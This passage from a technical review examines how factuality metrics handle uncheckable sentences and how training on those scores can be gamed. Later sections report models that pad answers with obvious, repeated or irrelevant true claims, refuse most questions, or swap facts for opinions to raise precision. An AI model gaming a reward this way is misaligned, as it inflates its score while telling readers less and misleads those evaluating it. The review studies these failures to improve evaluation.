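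ElementCheck provides the most recent figures on how many checkable sentences different models retain. Its main test set, FastFact-Sent, has 5,020 sentences that contain claims identified by human annotators, from answers to five kinds of general request. Two smaller sets cover vaccine ingredients called adjuvants and the chemistry of catalysts. The table gives the share of the test sentences that received a verdict:

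| Model used | General requests | Adjuvants | Catalysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7% | 89.0% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.6% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.7% | 79.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |

On general requests, the four newer models lose 7 to 10 per cent of the checkable sentences, and the small older model loses 15 per cent. SAFE discards almost nothing and covered 98.5 per cent of these sentences with GPT-4o-mini, so the matching procedure explains little of the loss.

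Gemini's low coverage on catalysts may partly result from good filtering. In that test set, experts marked the false sentences, and every other sentence counts as supported. A filter that correctly removed a transition or a piece of advice would therefore lose coverage.

Coverage also doesn't measure how many non-verifiable sentences the filter keeps. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter kept about 7,000 sentences from the general answers, so at least 2,000 had no counterpart among the 5,020 in the test set. Some of these may be non-verifiable. Others may state facts that are missing from the test set because its creators couldn't match 1,045 of the 6,953 human-checked claims to a sentence.

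None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. The closest evidence on a newer system comes from Liu and colleagues, who classified company statements and found that GPT-6 Luna labelled 78 per cent of sentences correctly. This suggests that a capable model still needs to learn how a particular group of annotators applies its labels. It doesn't show that newer models are worse at recognising checkable sentences, because the task had three classes and its own definitions.

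### Instructions inside the extraction prompt

VeriScore filters out non-verifiable sentences during claim extraction, not in a separate step. Song and colleagues give the extraction model each sentence between markers, with up to three sentences before it and up to one after. If the text answers a question, they put the question first. The model returns either a list of self-contained claims from the marked sentence or the phrase "No verifiable claim". Song and colleagues use worked examples to get the model to ignore advice, fiction and opinions.

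To test this prompt, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight collections and extracted claims with both VeriScore and SAFE, using GPT-4 for half the texts and Claude 3 for the other half. For each text, three raters chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of the 360 judgements, and the preference was marginal in 19 of those.

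All three raters agreed on 99 of the 120 texts, and Song and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.77. That value follows if two raters would agree half the time by chance, as they would if they chose between unnamed lists shown in random order. But almost every vote went to VeriScore, so two raters who voted at random in the same proportions would agree about 87 per cent of the time, and kappa would be only about 0.13. The preference for VeriScore is equally clear under both calculations, but kappa adds little evidence for it.

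The raters compared two lists and didn't count facts missing from both. They could therefore easily prefer a short, clean list, which fits VeriScore's results in the Claimify study. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. Several of the collections contained human writing, including Reddit posts, web pages and Wikipedia articles, so the test is weaker evidence about model-written reports.

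VeriScore's retention was poor in the Claimify study partly because it requires a claim to describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it, while Claimify's annotators accepted broader statements. On the general requests in FastFact-Sent, VeriScore covered about 85 per cent of the checkable sentences with GPT-4o-mini, almost the same as ElementCheck. The human-checked claims used to build that test set came from a prompt that follows VeriScore's definition, which probably explains much of the improvement.

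VeriFastScore combines labelling, claim extraction and verdicts in one trained model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model receives the whole answer and the search results, and returns a list of claims marked "supported" or "unsupported". It has no verdict for uncheckable claims, so it can only leave them out, and any it extracts will usually count as unsupported. In one answer about James Joyce's story "Araby", it extracted the literary interpretation that a riverbank signifies the main character's current position, and marked it as unsupported.

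One of the researchers reviewed 401 claims from 21 answers and judged about 10 per cent to be unverifiable, mostly because the original answer lacked a name, date or other key detail. The model also missed claims in about 29 per cent of the answers. In half of those, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so facts near the beginning were left out of the score, just as they would have been if the model had wrongly judged them unverifiable.

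Rajendhran and colleagues trained their model on VeriScore's output, so it also learned VeriScore's mistakes. On new answers, 83 per cent of its claims matched one of VeriScore's, and it found 86 per cent of the claims VeriScore found. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore rather than accuracy in recognising checkable statements. The training did help, since GPT-4o with three worked examples extracted no claims from about 29 per cent of the answers.

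A short instruction can also bias the score. *RankJudge* (2026) compares an assistant's answers with a reference document, and its prompt excludes filler, hedges and remarks that evaluate another statement. It also excludes claims that something is absent or untrue, unless the document directly contradicts them. A false denial can therefore lower the score, but a correct one can never raise it.

### A check on each claim after extraction

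SAFE's relevance check comes after extraction, and as Song and colleagues found, most of the claims that it removed were in fact relevant.

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, an answer about two kinds of knowledge. SAFE's relevance check removed the claim that a priori knowledge is independent of experience, which is the definition the answer needed, but kept "The implications are significant". SAFE extracted 57 claims from the answer's 19 sentences, and Wan and colleagues judged 39 of them (68 per cent) to be faulty. Many were repetitions, and others were vague, subjective or tautological. This rate comes from only one answer, so it doesn't generalise, but the example shows that a relevance check can miss most of the faults in a list of claims.

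A check for verifiability would do better, although it would still depend on the extractor. A check on one claim at a time can't detect when several overlapping claims repeat a single opinion, or restore a fact that the extractor missed. It also needs a model call for every claim, whereas a sentence filter needs only one per sentence or even one per answer.

### A separate verdict for uncheckable text

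Some systems have the verifier decide whether a sentence is checkable. In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues use the label "None" for sentences with no checkable claim and show the verifier the whole report alongside the sentence. This context helps it recognise a recap or work out what "this approach" means. But their formal task covers only verifiable sentences and has only the three factual verdicts, so the verifier's accuracy on DeepFact doesn't show how well it recognises non-verifiable ones.

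*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) is a benchmark that checks answers against a supplied document. One of its judge prompts has the judge label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or "no_rad", meaning it "does not require factual attribution". For the last label, the prompt mentions opinions and gives the example "Enjoy your fruit!"

Under this wording, the label depends on whether a sentence needs a source rather than whether anyone could check it. A judge that applies the label broadly will therefore remove common knowledge along with opinions, as DEER does.

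FaStfact's extraction prompt specifies verifiable claims only. If an ambiguous or subjective claim is extracted anyway, the verifier can label it "unverifiable", and the system drops it from the score. Claims given the separate verdict "not enough evidence" count against the model.

When the verifier finds no evidence for a claim, either verdict fits. Suppose an answer has 20 checkable claims, of which 14 are supported and six have no evidence. If the verifier calls three of those six "unverifiable", factual precision rises from 0.70 (14/20) to 0.82 (14/17). Over-exclusion inflates a score in this way when a labeller discards false claims more readily than true ones. It would be safer to judge verifiability in a separate call that doesn't include the evidence.

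Wan and colleagues also had people correct the claims that FaStfact's extractor produced for their benchmark. In an average answer, the annotators removed 1.2 claims, added 2.2, revised 0.9 and left 14.8 unchanged. They therefore removed about 7 per cent of the extracted claims, and the extractor had missed about 12 per cent of the final list. Some of the removed claims were probably duplicates, but the 7 per cent is close to the 8 per cent of VeriScore claims that both of Amatya and colleagues' annotators rejected. Wan and colleagues' annotators removed a larger share of claims for advice and essays (9.5 per cent) than for LongFact's factual questions (5.6 per cent).

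### Searching before deciding

The final approach makes the search results part of the decision. Li and Zubiaga (2025), in *RAVE*, argue that whether a claim is verifiable depends on the available evidence as well as on its wording. Their system extracts people, organisations, places, events and other central subjects from a sentence and searches the web for each. It gives every search snippet a relevance score $r$, based on how similar its meaning is to the sentence, and a credibility score $c$ between 0.4 and 1.0, based on the type of website. It combines them as

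$$\text{score} = 0.6\,r + 0.4\,c$$

and passes the three best snippets to GPT-4o with their scores. GPT-4o then labels the sentence verifiable or non-verifiable.

Li and Zubiaga tested this on tweets about COVID-19 and on the political speeches from Ni and colleagues' study. They compared it with GPT-4o working from the sentence alone and with GPT-4o given three random snippets from the same searches:

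| Information given to GPT-4o | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: verifiable ones found | Speeches: accuracy | Speeches: verifiable ones found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 82.1% | 80.5% | 67.9% | 49.7% |
| Sentence and random snippets | 80.5% | 83.9% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| RAVE | 83.3% | 84.6% | 70.1% | 53.4% |

Careful retrieval improves accuracy very little. Judging by the percentages, the test set had 251 tweets, and RAVE labelled three more of them correctly than GPT-4o did without a search. On the 816 sentences from speeches, RAVE gained 18 correct labels, but adding random snippets to the prompt gained 17. Merely having search results in the prompt seems to make GPT-4o slightly more likely to call a sentence verifiable.

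A labeller's accuracy on one kind of text is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. GPT-4o missed about half of the verifiable sentences in the speeches, but AFaCTA, using the same model, found 94.5 per cent of those in the Copilot answers. The speeches were harder because each sentence was given without its context, and 30 per cent of the verifiable ones named no entity to search for. RAVE missed, for example, a governor's remark that roads and bridges had needed "desperate improvements", which inspection records could test.

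In the tweets, RAVE accepted a candidate's promises to introduce mask mandates and free testing. It also rejected a sarcastic remark that compared the secret herbs and spices in KFC's chicken with the contents of COVID vaccines, even though the annotators had found a checkable fact in it.

The principle behind the method is more worrying than its modest results. If a report names an invented bus manufacturer, a search for the name finds nothing useful, and a labeller that treats the claim as uncheckable for that reason will remove the fabrication from the score. Li and Zubiaga's results don't separate true claims from false ones, so we don't know how often this would happen. A search can help identify what a vague name refers to, but if it finds nothing, the labeller should mark the claim "inconclusive", not "non-verifiable".

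### A decision procedure

Most of the decisions in these systems come down to five questions, which a labeller can ask in order:

1. Does the sentence assert anything? Headings, questions and commands usually don't. If one takes a fact for granted, write out that fact as a separate claim.
2. Is the assertion about the world outside the text? Announcements of what a section contains and remarks about the model's own search are not.
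3. Is it about the past or present? A reported plan or forecast passes if the sentence names who made it. The prediction itself doesn't pass yet.
4. Does it state the standard it relies on? Words such as "large", "best" and "should" need a figure, a comparison or a stated goal, unless every reasonable standard would give the same answer.
5. If only part of the sentence fails, can it be split? Keep the part that passes, along with any number, attribution or hedge that belongs to it.

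The procedure gives these results for the ten sentences about the city's buses:

| Sentences | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 ("2 Fleet costs") and 8 ("Will other cities follow?") | Stop at question 1, because they assert nothing |
| 2 ("This section compares costs.") | Stops at question 2, because it is about the text |
| 7 (the whole fleet by 2032) and 10 ("could transform urban life") | Stop at question 3, because they are about the future |
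| 6 ("That is an impressive result.") and 9 ("Councils should buy electric buses.") | Stop at question 4, because they state no standard |
| 3, 4 and 5 (the purchase, the price and the maintenance costs) | Verifiable |

The citation in sentence 4 is checked separately from the rest of the sentence. Sentence 9 should be easy to label, because nearly every scheme excludes advice that doesn't name a source or an effect. Three of the other labels are open to dispute.

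The label for sentence 7 is the most doubtful, because the sentence may report an existing plan. One of Claimify's prompts keeps a statement that a project "aims to double customer satisfaction by the end of the year". A labeller could also keep sentence 7 if the surrounding text mentioned the council's plan.

The label for sentence 10 depends on how the labeller treats hedges. Claimify's prompts reject "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare". But the prompt by Chen and colleagues tells the labeller to look for a documented association behind words like "could", so a labeller using it might extract a claim from sentence 10 about the effects of electric buses on cities.

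Sentence 6 looks like an opinion, but when software replaces "That" with what it refers to, the sentence becomes "The 12 per cent fall in maintenance costs is an impressive result", which contains the false figure from sentence 5. An extractor might produce the figure as a second claim, and the report would lose credit twice for one error. Claimify largely avoids this because its selection stage assesses the sentence before the disambiguation stage rewrites it, whereas VeriScore's prompt does both at once.

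Leaving out all three disputed sentences gives the passage a factual precision of 0.67. A labeller who included them as one claim each would raise precision to 0.83 if the verifier passed them all, or lower it to 0.33 if the verifier passed none.

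## Training on factuality scores, and reporting them

In a one-off evaluation, a mislabelled sentence is a measurement error. But when a developer trains a model to raise its factuality score, the model can learn to write more of the kinds of text that the labeller or verifier treats too leniently.

Training on precision rewards vagueness even when the labeller is perfect. Suppose a model could make ten claims about a city's buses, with a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of six and a 50 per cent chance on each of the other four. Stating all ten gives an expected precision of 0.77. If the model turns the four doubtful claims into opinions, which the labeller excludes, expected precision rises to 0.95. On average, the reader avoids two false statements but also loses two true ones.

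An imperfect labeller adds an incentive to pad the text with opinions, which raise precision if they pass the verifier more often than the model's factual claims do.

### Scores that rise without new facts

The first evidence came from tests of fixed metrics and involved no training. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six metrics that rate how well a summary agrees with its source document. They looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and chose the phrase "the document discusses", a sentence fragment. They also wrote a full sentence asserting that the summary's information was in the document.

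On four of the six metrics, these phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a real summary typically raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one hand-picked example, the score for a sentence about the British release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Scores barely changed on the metric that consisted of prompting GPT-4o-mini for a rating.

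None of these metrics extracts claims and checks them on the web, so the results don't carry over directly to VeriScore, whose extractor would probably discard "the document discusses". But metrics that do extract claims have a related weakness. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two models to write biographies full of obvious statements ("Adil Rami is a professional football player") or repeated ones. They then scored the results with FActScore, both as it stands and with a filter of their own called Core:

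| Writer of the biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 was released in 2019 and has very little knowledge of most people, but it scored 28 points higher than the ordinary version of a much better model. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model must be able to state at least one correct fact before repeating it can help.

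Core starts from a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X breathes". It gives each claim $c$ the weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H),$$

which is close to zero if the claim is almost certain given the list. It then selects the claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no selected claim implies another. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times therefore earns nothing.

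The filter addresses claims that are too easy to check but doesn't address claims that nobody can check. "Adil Rami is an inspiring figure" doesn't follow from the fact that he is a person who breathes, so Core would presumably give this opinion a fairly high weight. A metric that uses the filter would still need a verifiability labeller.

### Five training methods on one benchmark

Meanwhile, researchers were using factuality scores to train models. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five of these training methods. The original papers had used different models, data and metrics, so nobody could tell which method worked best. Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each result in its original setting, and none of the five reproduced in full.

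They then applied all five to the same starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the training data that each paper specified. For long answers, they used 495 requests for biographies and 253 fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact, and scored the answers with VeriScore. For short answers, they used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The table gives the precision of the long answers:

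| Method | What the training mainly rewards | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.351 | 0.618 |
| FLAME | Answers with high factual precision | 0.338 | 0.621 |
| FactAlign | Answers with above-average F1@100, and supported sentences | 0.343 | 0.598 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and refusals over wrong answers | 0.281 | 0.582 |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims, with a small bonus for quality | 0.342 | 0.624 |
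| FAITH | Short answers that match a reference | 0.374 | 0.101 |

No method clearly improved on the untrained model. FAITH's lead on biographies came from answers of about three words, which averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. The only other significant gain was in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies, which was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's after irrelevant claims were removed. That gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised $K$ from 20 to 23.

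On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy and FactGRPO lost about 18. The other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model.

KnowRL illustrates the incentive to say little. Its reward includes 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an expected

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

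so refusing pays better whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. The model that KnowRL's developers released refused 93 per cent of 500 SimpleQA questions, whereas its starting model refused 10 per cent. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent because the metric ignores refusals, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

A model doesn't always follow such an incentive. When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves with the paper's settings, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2 per cent. The refusal rate reached 97 to 100 per cent in four other runs, which used a higher learning rate or skipped a preparatory training stage.

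In their reproduction, Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on one small model, and usually for less time than the original researchers did. Many of the differences are also too small to distinguish from noise in VeriScore.

### The FactGRPO reward and filler claims

FactGRPO is the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the procedure makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. With $S$ supported claims out of $|C|$ counted, the reward is

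$$r = \frac{S}{|C|+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J.$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero. The second term rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The main version sets $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1, so the reward depends mostly on the first term.

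The first term doesn't measure whether a claim answers the question. If an answer has 20 claims and 14 are supported, the first term is 14/21, or 0.67. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 24/31, or 0.77. That gain is slightly larger than the 0.1 the answer would lose if the judge stopped preferring it.

Amatya and colleagues call such supported but irrelevant statements filler claims. They asked a model trained on the first term alone for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term. A second model, also trained with the judge's bonus, behaved much the same.

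They also used a language model to mark irrelevant claims, and stopped counting those claims as supported. Among the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. The published counts suggest that the irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model made 29.4 claims per answer, and the number counted as supported fell from 19.9 to 15.9. That lowers the supported share from 68 to 54 per cent, close to the reported fall of 12.7 points. Removing those four claims from the denominator too would lower it only to 63 per cent.

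The filter often removes claims it should keep. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, the filter was correct for 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed. They had chosen "irrelevant" whenever they were unsure, so the 55 per cent may be too high. If the rate is similar for the supported claims it removed, the fall on Alpaca-Fact should have been nearer 6 to 8 points than 11 to 15.

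These results establish that filler raises the reward, but not that training on the reward produced more filler. For each method that wrote long answers, 36 to 46 per cent of the biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. On biographies, the filter lowered FactGRPO's score by 4.1 points and the untrained model's by 6.8. But on Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO's score fell the most of any method, by 15.3 points.

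One likely reason is the short training run. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and the average reward hardly rose. They describe the run as a test of that fraction of the training, not of the method as a whole.

### Responses with no claims

If a response contains no claims, its precision is zero divided by zero, so the evaluator has to choose how to score it. Amatya and colleagues score such responses as zero, which gives FAITH a precision of 0.101 on Alpaca-Fact, by far the worst of all the methods. Excluding those responses raises it to 0.781, the best. Together, the two figures imply that only about 32 of FAITH's 248 answers contained any claims.

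Let $a$ be the share of responses with at least one claim, and let $P_a$ be the average precision of those responses. Scoring the others as zero gives

$$P = a\,P_a.$$

For FAITH, $a$ is about 0.13. The zero rule combines how often a model makes claims with how accurate those claims are, whereas excluding empty responses leaves only accuracy. Publishing $a$ alongside either score lets readers calculate the other.

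The zero rule also treats a refusal the same as an answer made up entirely of advice, because neither contains any claims. It would therefore penalize a good answer to a request for advice. A correct one-word answer may be treated the same way, because an extractor may find no claims in it.

It also does little to discourage opinions. A response of ten opinions scores 0, but a response of one supported fact and nine opinions scores 1 if the labeller excludes the opinions. Under F1@K with $K$ = 20, the second response would score only about 0.10, because it has one supported claim instead of 20.

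### Irrelevant claims and non-verifiable ones

A perfect verifiability labeller would still keep irrelevant filler if it can be checked. In a biography of Diego Suarez, for example, it would keep "Garden designers consider the soil type", because any gardening guide can confirm it. But a relevance filter would keep "Diego Suarez was a wonderful designer", which is on topic but can't be checked.

The reproduction provides much less evidence about non-verifiable items. In one biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles, such as "One Moment More", as separate claims and marked them as supported. The two annotators agreed that 8 per cent of the audited items were not claims, but this isn't an estimate for all the answers, because the researchers balanced the sample between supported and unsupported claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones.

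The two categories also overlap in the audit. Its guidelines class any statement about the answer, the task or the model as irrelevant. A relevance filter could therefore deny credit for "I don't have any information about Diego Suarez", though a verifiability labeller would have removed the sentence first.

Amatya and colleagues didn't measure whether training increased the share of opinions, hedges or advice. If the extractor counts one of these as a claim, that item raises the expected value of the first term in FactGRPO's reward when its pass rate is above $S/(|C|+1)$. With the untrained model's average counts, that threshold is about 0.42 on biographies and 0.65 on Alpaca-Fact. Adding opinions would therefore raise this term most on the subjects where the model is least accurate. Researchers could test whether a model learns to do this by labeling the same kinds of answers before and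 after training and comparing the non-verifiable shares.

### The original case for the reward

The researchers behind FactGRPO knew about filler. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. They added the judge to the reward to prevent this, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports what happened with and without it. The figures are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's:

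| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The third row is better evidence of gaming than anything in the reproduction. By precision and supported claims, the model in that row is the best of those with no judge in the reward, and its precision is the highest in the table. Yet GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

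The results in the fourth row support using the judge, since the win rate rises above 50 per cent while precision stays 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's. But a win rate is based on whole answers, so a judge may prefer a better-organised answer even if it contains ten irrelevant facts. A filter applied to each claim would have tested the fix more directly.

The reward and the final evaluation also use the same method. The researchers used a faster version of VeriScore for training and the original for the results, and the two versions ran on different language models. This reduces the risk that the model learned one verifier's quirks, but both versions give credit for filler. The researchers acknowledge this risk and report no human validation, citing the cost.

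The reproduction doesn't refute the 23-point gain. On biographies, the original training raised precision from 25.9 to 47.1 per cent. When Amatya and colleagues tested the original setup with shorter training, precision rose from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent. They had predicted a small gain because they trained for so few steps. A full-length run, scored with and without irrelevant claims, would show how much of the published gain is real.

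### Reporting claims that nobody settled

Evaluators can make gaming easier to spot by publishing more than one number. Two benchmarks for deep research reports already separate errors from claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute.

Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, tested four agents on equity research, which analyses listed companies for investors. They publish three rates. The factuality rate is the share of claims that the cited source supports, and the hallucination rate is the share that does not appear in the cited source. The non-verification rate covers links that are inaccessible, too generic, or lead to pages whose content changes. The table shows the results for reports modelled on those of one of two research firms. The last column is calculated from the others:

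| Agent | Factuality | Hallucination | Non-verification | Factuality without the non-verified claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 88% |
| Perplexity | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% | 82% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% | 79% |
| Grok | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% | 47% |

The separate rates show that Gemini's main problem was links the checker couldn't use, while Grok often cited pages that didn't contain the claim. A single score would make the two look almost equally unreliable.

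The non-verification rate reflects unusable links, not uncheckable text. The benchmark has no category for text that is uncheckable by nature, so an opinion with a working link would count as either factual or hallucinated. However, it scores forecasts separately, for example by comparing target prices with actual share prices three and six months later.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, checked 900 reports from nine systems. Their agent searches the web for evidence on statements with or without citations and labels each one "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". The published score is the share labelled "Right", so an unknown statement costs as much as a wrong one. Leaving out the unknown statements would reverse the order of two pairs of systems:

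| System | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Published score | Score without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Grok 4 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% | 85.0% |

The counts are averages per report. Readers can do this calculation only because Wang and colleagues published all three.

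The counts don't show how much text the agent skipped. It is instructed to focus on core statements that it can check publicly, rather than verify every sentence. This keeps most headings and opinions out of the score, but it also gives the agent a lot of discretion. It checked about 4.6 statements per thousand characters in DeepSeek's reports and 1.1 in OpenAI's. OpenAI's reports may have contained more commentary, or the agent may have skipped more facts in them because they were over seven times as long. Counting the excluded sentences by type would help distinguish these explanations.

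### A minimal report

Amatya and colleagues recommend that future comparisons include claim counts, abstention rates and scores that take relevance into account. Non-verifiable text calls for a few more figures, most of which an evaluation pipeline already produces:

- the number of sentences in the text
- the share labelled non-verifiable, by type
- the number of claims counted
- the supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims, each counted separately
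- the rule for responses with no claims, and how many responses it affected
- the score with non-verifiable items excluded, with all of them counted as unsupported, and with all of them counted as supported

The table shows this report for the bus passage, assuming the verifier finds an audit that refutes sentence 5. The last column is for a version written by a model that has learned to avoid risky claims. That version replaces "Maintenance costs fell by 12 per cent" with "Maintenance costs look promising" and leaves the other nine sentences unchanged.

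| Item | Original passage | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 10 | 10 |
| Non-verifiable sentences | 7 (70%) | 8 (80%) |
| Headings and framing | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) |
| Judgements | 1 (10%) | 2 (20%) |
| Predictions | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Questions | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Advice | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Speculation | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Claims counted | 3 | 2 |
| Supported | 2 | 2 |
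| Contradicted | 1 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 0 |
| Responses with no claims (rule: score 0) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Precision, non-verifiable sentences excluded | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Precision, all counted as unsupported | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision, all counted as supported | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Precision alone overstates how much better the cautious version is. That version removes the false statement, but the number of supported claims hasn't changed, the share of judgements has doubled, and readers now learn nothing about maintenance costs.

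The two extreme scores are bounds, not a margin of error. An evaluator could narrow the range by running the verifier on a sample of the excluded sentences and publishing the pass rate. If the pipeline splits sentences into claims, the sample should consist of the items the extractor would have produced from those sentences.

A training reward has to be a single number, so reporting more figures can't remove the incentive to game it. But developers can track those figures during training. If precision rises while the number of supported claims stays flat and the share of non-verifiable sentences grows, the model is probably learning to avoid verifiable claims instead of getting more of them right.
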